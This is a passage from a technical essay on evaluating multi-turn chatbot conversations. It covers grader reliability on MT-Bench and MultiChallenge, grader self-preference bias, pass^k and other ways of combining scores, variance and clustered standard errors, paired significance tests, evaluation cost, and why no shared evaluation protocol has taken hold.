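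Only a grade for the whole conversation, such as τ-bench's database check, separates the two. AgentBoard, one of the benchmarks in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, gives partial credit for each sub-goal an agent reaches. A single grade still depends on what the evaluator asks about. The dinner conversation passes if the evaluator asks whether the user got a usable list, but it might fail if the evaluator asks whether the user had to catch the model's mistake.

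### Programs, people and language models

A program could grade the shopping list by searching it for words such as "chicken", "beef" and "anchovy". It would catch the chicken stock, cost almost nothing and give the same result every time. But it would wrongly pass a list with Worcestershire sauce, which traditionally contains anchovies, and fail one with vegetarian chicken pieces. Programs work better when the rule concerns the form of the text, as in Multi-IF, or when the answer is a number. In MathChat-Bench, a maths benchmark described by Zhang and colleagues, a program compares answers to follow-up questions with known solutions, while a language model grades explanations of an error.

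Human graders can handle cases like the sauce and the vegetarian chicken, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. They can also miss facts that the conversation doesn't show, as the τ-bench participants did when they judged orders without seeing the database. Experts can also write the rubric, which lists the pass conditions that a grader applies. For DistressBench, which Scale AI's Scale Labs released in October 2026, clinicians wrote 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and the rubrics for grading the replies.

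A language model costs less than a human grader and can apply a written question on almost any subject. But a conversation is harder to grade than a single answer. More replies are acceptable. When the user asked for a menu, for example, the tested model could reasonably have asked about the budget first. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, attribute some of the subjectivity in Scale's benchmark to this freedom, because small ambiguities in a task or its rubric can then affect the result. A grader marking the second reply also can't know whether the tested model will correct a mistake later. And to fail the chicken stock, the grader has to remember the vegetarian guest from the first message, which the tested model didn't do.

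### GPT-4 as a grader in 2023

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts on six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions with those of 58 people, most of them graduate students. The graders saw two models' replies and chose the better one or declared a tie. GPT-4 also graded replies one at a time out of 10, and the researchers converted those marks into comparisons.

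| Who agreed | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, without ties | 85% | 85% |
| Two people, without ties | 81% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and a person, with ties | 66% | 66% |
| Two people, with ties | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-4's single marks and a person, with ties | 60% | 59% |

The first two rows made GPT-4 look as reliable as a human grader and helped make model graders common, but they leave out more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. MT-Bench's published scores also come from the single marks, averaged over both turns. On the second turn, with ties included, those marks matched human judgments eight percentage points less often than human judgments matched each other.

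With ties excluded, GPT-4's agreement with human judges rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. GPT-4 was therefore much more reliable at telling a strong model from a weak one than at ranking two models of similar quality.

Even in two-turn conversations, GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier reply that a follow-up referred to when the researchers put the two turns in separate prompts. Showing both complete conversations in one prompt reduced the problem considerably.

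Errors in the replies could also mislead GPT-4. In a small test on ten maths questions, each run with the replies in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The researchers describe one case where it could solve the problem when asked separately. The failures fell to three when GPT-4 first worked out its own answer and was then shown that answer as a reference. A conversation can expose a grader to more of these errors, since one confident mistake may recur over several turns.

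### A narrow question for each conversation

For MultiChallenge, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues first gave the grader the whole conversation, the model's last reply and the general pass and fail conditions for that category of test. The grader agreed with experienced human raters 36% of the time. For each conversation, people then wrote a yes-or-no question that a grader could answer from the last reply alone. Agreement rose to 93% and was above 92% in all four categories. The outcome was the same with GPT-4o and Claude as graders.

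According to the paper, "yes" means a pass, but when the question is whether any suggested dessert contains nuts, the passing answer should be "no". Anyone who runs the test therefore needs a record of the passing answer to each question.

An agreement rate of 36% on a pass-or-fail decision is worse than tossing a coin. The human raters passed about 23% of the replies, so a grader that failed everything would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. If agreement here simply means the share of matching verdicts, then

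0.23 × (share of good replies passed) + 0.77 × (share of bad replies failed) = 0.36.

The grader passed most of the bad replies. It caught 17% of them if it passed every good reply, and at most 47% even if it failed every good reply.

The improvement from the narrow questions is more modest when 93% is compared with 77%, but it is still large. Automatic and human grading also ranked the six tested models in the same order, and their scores differed by no more than 1.6 points.

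The narrow question helps because its author has already worked out which fact about the user the reply must respect. GPT-4o passed only 5% of the conversations that depended on such facts, so it was a poor choice for spotting when another model had forgotten one. But a grader doesn't need to remember the conversation to check recipes for nuts, so it can be weaker at conversation than the models it grades.

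The same narrow question misses other failures. A model that refuses to suggest any desserts passes on a literal reading, because it has suggested none with nuts. A model also passes if it leaves out the ingredient lists the user asked for or gives a baking temperature that would burn the cake. A second question could catch each of these failures, but only if someone thinks to include it.

The 93% also comes from favourable conditions. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues left out conversations whose question was too hard for current models to answer. They measured agreement on replies from the same six models whose failures people had reviewed while building the test, so the questions may fit those failures better than those of later models.

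### One model, several scores

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported two MultiChallenge scores for every model, one graded by GPT-4o, the usual grader, and one graded by o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers.

| Model | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by o3-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44.9 | 52.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.8 | 50.1 | 6.3 |
| o3-mini | 39.9 | 50.2 | 10.3 |
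| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 46.2 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.8 | 42.2 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8 | 39.9 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.3 | 25.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0 | 31.1 | 16.1 |

Every score rose, by 9 points on average, but unevenly enough to change how the models compared. GPT-4.1 nano went from 5 points below GPT-4o mini to more than 5 points above it. GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o shrank from the 10.5 points given in the announcement to 6.3.

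OpenAI said that GPT-4o "frequently mis-scores" replies and that o3-mini was significantly more accurate on the samples OpenAI had inspected, but it published no error rates. Frequent errors are hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's 93% agreement with people. If both graders read the same replies, they must have disagreed on roughly 16% of the replies from GPT-4.1 nano. Either at least one grader was wrong far more than 7% of the time on that model, or both were wrong on different replies. GPT-4o may have agreed closely with people on replies from 2024 but done worse on replies from newer models.

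Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported a score of 69.6 for GPT-5, with o3-mini as the only grader. That is 31 points above GPT-4.1's original 38.3, but the gain is 23 points when the same grader is used for both models.

Scale also changed the grader, but chose a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gupta and Siegel announced the change in March 2026. They said Scale had also revised about 54 tasks, a fifth of Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' benchmark, to tighten questions and remove cases where several replies could plausibly pass. A note on the benchmark's leaderboard dates both changes to 3 February. The table compares scores on that leaderboard with those OpenAI published in August 2025.

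| Model | OpenAI, graded by o3-mini | Scale, graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 63.2 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 62.3 | 59.0 | −3.3 |
| o3 | 60.4 | 56.6 | −3.8 |
| o4-mini | 57.5 | 44.9 | −12.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 39.4 | −6.8 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but o3 leads o4-mini by 3 points in one and by 12 in the other, so subtracting a fixed amount from one set of scores won't give the other. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the grader, because the revised tasks and the model settings may have contributed to the differences.

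GPT-4.1 now has three scores under the same benchmark name. OpenAI and Scale each replaced GPT-4o with a grader they considered more accurate. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 with the original grader, 46.2 with OpenAI's replacement and 39.4 with Scale's. The public figures aren't enough to tell which score is closest to what experts would give. Gupta and Siegel report that agreement with people rose by more than 5 percentage points, but they don't give the rate before or after. If it had started at 93%, it would have risen above 98%. It seems likelier that the old grader's agreement had already fallen below 93%, which would fit OpenAI's complaint.

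An evaluator who has saved the replies can regrade them with the new grader to make the comparison fair again, but readers who have only the published scores can't do this.

In March, Gupta and Siegel wondered whether a score of 66 might be a soft ceiling for current methods. By October, Scale Labs listed GPT 6.1 Sol at 81.95 and Gemini 4 Argon at 78.70. Grading errors matter more as scores rise. A model that scores 82 fails 18% of the time, so a grader that is wrong on 5% of replies makes more than a quarter as many mistakes as the model does.

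### How well newer graders find flaws

A small check suggests that graders have improved since 2023. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses GPT-5 to compare replies written with the full conversation history and replies written with a shortened one. One of the researchers judged 80 of the comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-5 about quality in 74 of them, ties included. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 96%, and only one person did the check.

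*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives graders a much harder test. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, and one conversation contains a single planted flaw, such as breaking an instruction from an earlier turn. To get an item right, the grader has to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw, from seven options. With five turns, a random guess would be right once in 70 tries. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked 1,200 pairs, and later filtering left 652.

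The researchers rated 21 graders on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of a right answer by ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 and gpt-oss-20b last with 762. On a pair that the weakest grader would get right 10% of the time, the strongest would be right about 99% of the time. Weak graders also labelled far too many flaws as evasion.

Newer graders weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 11th, below the older Sonnet 4.6, and four rewritten prompts didn't make it as accurate as Opus 4.6. Tang and colleagues think it often decided after too little reasoning. The grading method also affected the ranking. When graders scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10, their ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from comparing pairs.

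When the researchers had Opus 4.7 write the pairs of conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh as a grader and Opus rose from 11th to third, while the other 19 graders hardly moved. Tang and colleagues call this a self-preference, but the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so liking its own style wouldn't help a grader pick the worse one. A model may instead find it easier to recognize flaws that it wrote itself. This is a reason for caution with any multi-turn benchmark in which the same model writes the conversations and grades the replies.

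There is little direct evidence on whether graders become less accurate as conversations get longer. GPT-4's agreement with people hardly changed between MT-Bench's first and second turns, but two turns are too few to show a trend. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) warns that grading gets much worse once a conversation exceeds what a model can take in, but bases this on earlier work. In *DialogueForge* (2025), the grader judged simulated chats free of AI involvement less often at 12 turns than at six. The longer chats may have sounded more artificial, or the grader may have had more text in which to find a suspicious line. A better test would plant the same flaw in short and long versions of one conversation and compare how often graders find it.

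### Graders and their own model family

A developer that grades its own model with another of its models invites an obvious suspicion. Zheng and colleagues looked for this bias in 2023 and couldn't establish it, because GPT-4 and Claude seemed to favour their own answers but also favoured some other models'. To separate favouritism from general leniency, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, calculated

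self-preference ratio = (how often the grader passes a criterion that its own reply fails) / (how often it does so for unrelated models).

A lenient grader that wrongly passes 15% of failed replies, whichever model wrote them, has a ratio of 1. If it passes 15% of its own failed replies but only 10% of other models', the ratio is 1.5.

In the study, 12 models answered prompts and graded one another on yes-or-no criteria. A program could determine the correct verdicts for two of the benchmarks, so differences of taste played no part. On one of these, a coding test, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. It was also the most accurate grader on that test, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the ratio is large partly because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failures. On the other, which uses checkable writing instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

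The third benchmark, HealthBench, tests medical chat with criteria that require judgment, so the researchers used the majority vote of five models as the reference. Of the graders that showed a clear bias, six favoured themselves and four were harder on themselves. The bias shifted scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a similar mix using a different statistical method. Claude and GPT graders gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama 3 8B gave itself lower scores. Because the bias varies between graders, changing the grader can help one model and hurt another, and a fixed correction won't remove the effect.

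Removing the names from the replies doesn't help much either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every grader ranked its own medical answer higher than outside graders did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. Graders apparently favor writing or reasoning that resembles their own. A majority vote of graders from several companies works better. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, it reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as the individual graders.

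On MultiChallenge, a grader bias of a few points would be enough to change the leader. In March 2026, with a Google model as the grader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by 2.3 points. Gupta and Siegel give no figures on whether the grader treats Google's models differently, so that lead deserves little weight. GPT 6.1 Sol's lead of 3.25 points over Gemini 4 Argon in October is less open to this doubt because, if Gemini 2.5 Pro was still the grader, any bias towards Google's models would have worked against the leader. But Scale Labs gives margins of error of about 4 and 5 points for the two scores, so the difference could be due to chance.

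## Combining scores and measuring uncertainty

After grading each reply, the evaluator has to combine the grades into one score and estimate how much of that score is due to chance. Both steps can change which model appears to be better.

### Mean, minimum and maximum

Suppose two models each have many five-turn conversations, and a grader passes or fails every reply. Model A passes each turn with probability 0.9, independently of the other turns. Model B passes all five turns in 84% of conversations and fails all five in the rest, perhaps because it sometimes misreads the opening request and never recovers.

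| Rule for each conversation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five grades | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Minimum (every reply must pass) | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Maximum (one pass is enough) | 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999 | 0.84 |

Model A leads by 6 points under the mean and trails by 25 under the minimum.

The mean suits episodic conversations, where each good reply is useful on its own, as when someone asks for a product description, a translation and a shorter version. The minimum makes more sense when one bad reply ruins the whole conversation, as when a user with an allergy asks for a week of recipes. The maximum suits a user who can recognize a right answer and stop there, such as a programmer who can test the code. It overstates the model's usefulness to anyone else, because a right answer is little help to a user who can't tell it from the wrong ones.

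Benchmarks use all three rules. *UniDial-EvalKit* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists Multi-IF among those that take the mean over turns, and MT-Bench-101 and the safety test SafeDialBench among those that take the minimum. Laban and Hayashi take the maximum, counting the best answer in a sharded conversation. Jia, Zhao and colleagues, whose toolkit takes the minimum by default, warn that overall scores often reflect the rule for combining turns more than the model's abilities.

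Using the minimum also makes scores depend on conversation length. Model A would score 0.81 over two turns and 0.35 over ten, although it is equally good at every turn. Grading errors build up in the same way. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of good replies, a perfect model scores 0.98 with the mean, but with the minimum it scores 0.90 over five turns and 0.82 over ten.

An evaluator who grades several qualities of one conversation faces the same choice. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on simulated phone calls. A call passes on accuracy only if the agent leaves the database in the right state, follows the company's policy, and speaks details such as confirmation codes correctly. GPT-Realtime-1.5 got the database right in 74% of calls but met all three conditions in 47%.

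### Repeated attempts at the same task

Running a task several times produces another set of results to combine. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this in τ-bench called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The older pass@k, from tests of code generation, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimates for that task are

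pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Only two attempts failed, so any four include at least one success, and pass@4 is 100%. The plain success rate for the same eight attempts is 75%.

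Some benchmarks calculate pass^k differently. Bogavelli and colleagues raise each task's success rate to the power k, which in this example gives 0.75⁴, or 32%, instead of 21%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. The difference can be large when k equals the number of attempts. For an agent that succeeds in four of five attempts, the shortcut gives a pass^5 of 33%, while Yao's formula gives zero.

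In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. They rightly take this as evidence of inconsistency. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of completing each task, however, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because GPT-4o completed many of the tasks nearly every time.

An agent can have a lower pass^k than another and still help as many customers. If one agent always completes three-quarters of its tasks and never completes the rest, and another completes every task three times out of four, each helps 75% of customers who try once, but their pass^4 scores are 75% and 32%. The first agent is still worth more to a company, which can learn which requests it fails and send those to human staff. So pass^k is useful as a measure of predictability, alongside the average success rate.

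Recent agents' results still vary a good deal between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 of 87 tasks passed at least once in five runs, but only 12 passed all five. On one group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 54% and a pass^3 of 31%.

The choice between these measures can reverse a ranking of real systems. The table shows accuracy for the three systems with the highest pass@1, or average success rate, in Bogavelli and colleagues' tests. Two combine a speech recognizer, a language model and a speech synthesizer. The third, GPT-Realtime-1.5, handles speech directly.

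| System | Database right | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 + Sonic 3 | 61% | 50% | 81% | 22% |
| Scribe + Gemini 3 Flash + Conversational v3 | 74% | 49% | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 74% | 47% | 71% | 28% |

The order under pass@5 is the reverse of the order under pass^5, but each figure has a margin of error of 4 to 6 points, so the reversal could be due to chance.

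### Where the variation comes from

A score can vary by chance for several reasons. The benchmark contains one set of tasks out of many that its builders could have written. The tested model words its replies differently on each run, and so does the simulated user, if there is one. A model grader may also give different verdicts on the same reply.

The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (1.96, to be exact) on either side of the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set and splits the variance, the square of the standard error, into two parts. With M tasks and N runs of each,

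variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance within a task / N) / M.

Scores vary between tasks because some tasks are harder than others, and within a task because runs differ. Repeating each task reduces only the error from the within-task variance. In Miller's example, the chance of success on each task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, which makes the between-task variance 1/12 and the within-task variance 1/6. With 100 such tasks, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points with one run per task and 3.5 with four, and more runs cannot bring it below 2.9.

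The relative size of the two parts varies from test to test. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, differences between runs made up about 22% of the variance in Claude Sonnet's scores, so four runs per task would cut the total variance by only about a sixth. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures an agent's consistency by the remaining share, called the intraclass correlation. But that share also rises when a benchmark mixes very easy tasks with very hard ones, so it can't be used to compare agents tested on different benchmarks.

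In a study of simulated phone calls, Bogavelli and colleagues found that differences between repeated runs of the same call accounted for 40% to 80% of the variance in scores assigned by a model, while the grader's own inconsistency accounted for 6% to 38%. They also had to rerun 12% of calls because the simulated user made errors, nearly always by departing from its instructions. A benchmark that didn't check for these errors would have counted some of them against the agent.

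Variance estimates from a few runs are unreliable. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, ran the whole test three times with each of two models, simulating new conversations each time. The success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When one fixed set of conversations was graded three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. Repeating the whole test should produce at least as much variation as repeating only the grading, so Kimi's lower figure for the full test probably reflects the small number of runs. Neither this test nor the phone calls separated the agent's randomness from the simulated user's, since each rerun changed both.

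A larger experiment measured variation without a simulated user. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which is typical of their results, the number of runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is about

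2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / (difference in points)²,

or nine runs for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference. Even then, the result applies only to those 500 tasks.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation at temperature 0, and one agent's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so the setting had changed what they were measuring. Miller shows that a lower temperature can also turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. For example, if a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, temperature 0 turns each chance into a certain pass or a certain failure, and the variance between questions triples.

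Error bars often cover only some of these sources of uncertainty. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents, repeated the same 100 simulated calls three times and says its error bars exclude the choice of scenarios and errors by the grader. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes benchmarks that report differences between runs as if they were the only source of uncertainty. A model could give identical answers in every run and still lead because of which questions the builders happened to include.

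None of these calculations detects an error that recurs on every run. If a simulated customer always reveals too much, or a grader always favours one company's models, more runs narrow the interval without correcting the error.

### Turns in one conversation are not independent

A benchmark that grades every reply has many more grades than conversations. Treating those grades as independent makes the score look more precise than it is, because one misunderstanding can affect several replies in the same conversation.

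Suppose models A and B each complete 100 of the five-turn conversations described above, and the evaluator reports the mean. Treating the 500 turns as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points for A and 1.6 for B. The figure for A is correct because its failures are unrelated. But B passes or fails all five turns together, so its 500 grades amount to only 100 independent results, and its true standard error is 3.7 points. If the two models' results are unrelated, A's 6-point lead is 2.8 standard errors by the wrong calculation and 1.5 by the right one. An evaluator using the wrong calculation would therefore normally count the lead as a real difference when the data don't support that conclusion.

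Most models fall somewhere between A and B. If each conversation has m grades and any two of them have correlation r, the variance is larger than the naive calculation suggests by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r.

Even a weak correlation matters when m is large. LoCoMo asks 1,986 questions about roughly ten conversations, or about 199 per conversation. If r were only 0.05, the factor would be 10.9, and the benchmark would be about as informative as 182 independent questions. A score of 60% would have a standard error of 3.6 points rather than 1.1.

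The 0.05 is invented, but Miller measured effects of similar size in existing tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, an Anthropic model's standard error tripled when he used a clustered standard error, which accounts for questions sharing a passage. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. For conversations, *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) examined 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 conversations and found that ignoring the dependence between turns produces substantially more false findings. The strength of that dependence varied greatly with what was measured, so no single correction works for every score.

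One simple remedy is to calculate one score per conversation and work out the standard error from those scores. Another is to repeatedly resample whole conversations from the data and see how much the result varies. Either estimate is rough with only ten conversations, as in LoCoMo.

Standard errors should also account for repeated runs of the same task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 different tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

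### Can MultiChallenge separate its leaders?

In March 2026, Gupta and Siegel listed Gemini 3 Pro first on MultiChallenge with a score of 65.67, followed by the "thinking" versions of GPT-5.1 (63.41) and GPT-5 (63.19). The three scores were within 2.5 points of each other.

The original benchmark has 273 conversations. Gupta and Siegel gave no new total after their revision, so 273 is the best available count. For a score of 63%, the standard error is

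√(0.63 × 0.37 / 273) = 0.029,

or 2.9 points. The true figure is probably slightly larger. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues calculated the overall score in their paper as the plain average of four category scores, so the 41 conversations about document versions counted as much as the 113 about facts concerning the user. If a model scored about 63% in every category, this weighting would raise the standard error to 3.1 points and make the 95% interval about 6 points on either side.

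The leaderboard's 95% intervals are much narrower. Scale Labs gives ±2.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro, ±2.1 for GPT-5.1, ±1.6 for GPT-5 and ±0.46 for Kimi K2.5. Intervals this narrow can't include the uncertainty from using only 273 conversations. They probably reflect only differences between repeated runs, though Scale Labs doesn't explain the calculation on the leaderboard.

The leaderboard also uses these intervals to rank models. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. In February 2026, this rule put the three leaders and o3-pro in joint first place. The rule can also favor a model with a less precise score. On a later version of the leaderboard, GPT-5 mini ranked fifth with 58.99 ± 4.07, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked seventh with 60.61 ± 0.38. GPT-5 mini ranked higher despite its lower score because fewer models had intervals entirely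 above its wide one.

All the models answered the same conversations, so a paired analysis can compare them one conversation at a time. Conversations that both models pass, or both fail, don't affect the difference between their scores, so shared difficulty cancels out. If two models had taken different tests of the same size, the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 × √2, or 4.1 points, and only a gap of about 8 points or more would be convincing.

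A lead of 2.5 points is about seven conversations. How convincing that lead is depends on how often the two models get different results. The table gives three invented cases, with every conversation counted equally. The last column uses an exact version of McNemar's test to give the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two models were equally good.

| Conversations with different results | Only the leader passes | Only the other model passes | Standard error of the difference | Probability by chance |
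|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 1.1 points | 4% |
| 27 | 17 | 10 | 1.9 points | 25% |
| 63 | 35 | 28 | 2.9 points | 45% |

A seven-conversation lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold only if the two models get different results on nine conversations or fewer. Such close agreement is unlikely with one run each. Wang compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as one model's own standard error. For MultiChallenge that would be 2.9 points, as in the last row.

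Repeated runs could change this, because many of the disagreements in a single run are due to chance. Averaging several runs removes much of that noise and leaves the differences in how reliably the two models handle each conversation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the gap. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. MultiChallenge has more items, so the same method might well separate models 2.5 points apart. However, Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and nobody has shown that the same holds for conversations graded by a model.

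A paired analysis needs each model's result on every conversation, which a table of averages doesn't provide. Evaluators can also use paired analysis to compare consistency. For example, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds on every run, then uses McNemar's test to check whether changing the agent's setup makes a difference.

MultiChallenge is large enough to detect larger gaps between models. GPT 6.1 Sol scored 81.95 in October, 16 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score in March. That gap is about four standard errors even without pairing, provided that the grader and tasks stayed the same.

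### Why longer conversations cost more

More conversations and more runs both reduce uncertainty, but the price of each conversation rises quickly with its length. A chat model normally has to read the whole history again before every reply. If each user message has 100 tokens and each reply 300, the total input over T turns is

100 × T(T + 1)/2 + 300 × T(T − 1)/2.

| Turns | Input tokens | Output tokens |
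|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 5 | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 78,000 | 6,000 |

Doubling a conversation from 10 to 20 turns doubles the output tokens but quadruples the input tokens. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which reduces the added cost. A simulated user also has to read the growing conversation, as does a grader that checks each reply in context. If the evaluation scores only the last reply, using a fixed history costs far less because the model reads the transcript once. For ten turns, that takes 3,700 input tokens instead of 19,000.

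Instructions add to the bill because the model reads them again at every step. In Yao and colleagues' 2024 tests, input made up 95.9% of the GPT-4o agent's cost, mainly because of the long company policy and tool descriptions. Together, the agent and the simulated customer cost $0.61 per shop task. At that rate, one attempt at all 115 tasks costs about $70, and the eight attempts needed for pass^8 cost about $560. (The paper puts a single attempt per task at around $200, which fits three attempts better.)

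On a fixed budget, new tasks reduce uncertainty more than repeated runs do. If the evaluator can afford R conversations in total and runs each task N times, the number of tasks is R/N, and Miller's formula becomes

variance of the score = (N × variance between tasks + variance within a task) / R.

This is smallest when N is 1. Repeats are worth running when no more tasks are available, or when the evaluator wants to measure the model's consistency, since pass^k requires at least k attempts.

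On a fixed budget, longer conversations also reduce precision. If input tokens make up most of the cost, an evaluator who moves from 10-turn to 20-turn conversations can afford only about a quarter as many, which roughly doubles the standard error.

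## Why no shared protocol has taken hold

### From user studies to question sets

Researchers evaluated conversations long before chat models existed, and they mostly did it by asking users. In 1997 Marilyn Walker and colleagues published PARADISE, a framework for comparing spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services for train times. People carried out set tasks with a system and then filled in a questionnaire about how satisfied they were. The researchers also recorded whether each task succeeded and what it cost the user in turns, time and corrections. They scored a system as

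performance = α × N(κ) − [w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …].

Here κ is task success, adjusted for the success expected by chance, and each c is a cost. N expresses a quantity as a number of standard deviations from its average, so that seconds and turns can go into the same sum. Walker and colleagues used regression to find the weights α and w that best predicted users' satisfaction.

PARADISE set an evaluation procedure but let developers choose the tasks. It could be used for both a train information service and an email reader, and the developers of each could learn from their own users how much a wasted turn mattered. But each new system had to be tested with a new group of users.

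Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams that began in 2016, also relied on users. Owners of Alexa devices chatted with a team's program and rated the conversation from one to five. The goal was a program that could hold a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes. The same pool of users rated all the finalists over the same period, which made their ratings comparable, but a team that built a better program a year later could not enter it in the earlier contest.

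Developers of language models measured progress on fixed sets of questions, such as the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU, because a program could mark thousands of answers quickly. When these models became chat products in late 2022, developers already had an accepted way to report progress that didn't involve a user.

The usual training method may have strengthened this habit. The essay *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* says that AI labs mostly didn't evaluate whether a model could solve a problem with a user over several turns, and traces this to how they collect human preferences. Annotators rate one reply at a time, so a clarifying question looks worse to them than an immediate answer, because they never see the better answer it would have led to. Published recipes for training open models also consist mainly of single-turn data, according to *TurnWise*, and their developers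 add multi-turn data without systematically considering what it contributes.

### The rise and decline of MT-Bench

MT-Bench came closest to being a standard. From mid-2023, anyone with access to GPT-4 could run its 80 two-turn conversations cheaply and get a single score out of 10. Developers of open models began to quote that score at release. Mistral, for example, reported a score of 8.30 for Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. The tasks, the grader and the scoring rule were the same for everyone, and readers had come to expect the score.

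Scores soon approached the top of the scale. GPT-4 had scored 8.99 when the benchmark appeared, so an open model was already within 0.7 points of the best model of 2023, and later models could improve on GPT-4 by only about one point. GPT-4 was also the grader, and it was unreliable at ranking closely matched models. *TurnWise* says that both MT-Bench and the longer MT-Eval are becoming saturated, meaning that strong models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them.

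MT-Bench-101 also does little to separate recent models. When Jia and colleagues ran five models from late 2025 and early 2026 on seven multi-turn benchmarks, all five scored between 85 and 94 on MT-Bench-101. On their measure of how well each benchmark separated the models, MT-Bench-101 had the lowest score, 0.03, while most of the others scored between 0.09 and 0.18.

Saturation explains why developers stopped relying on MT-Bench but not why they failed to agree on a replacement, since single-turn tests also become saturated and evaluators replace them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines its results into an Intelligence Index. In September 2026 it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because models had saturated it, and added two harder tests in the same update (Artificial Analysis, 2026). MultiChallenge was the natural successor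 to MT-Bench, but OpenAI and Scale now use different graders for the scores they publish on it.

### What evaluators and developers report now

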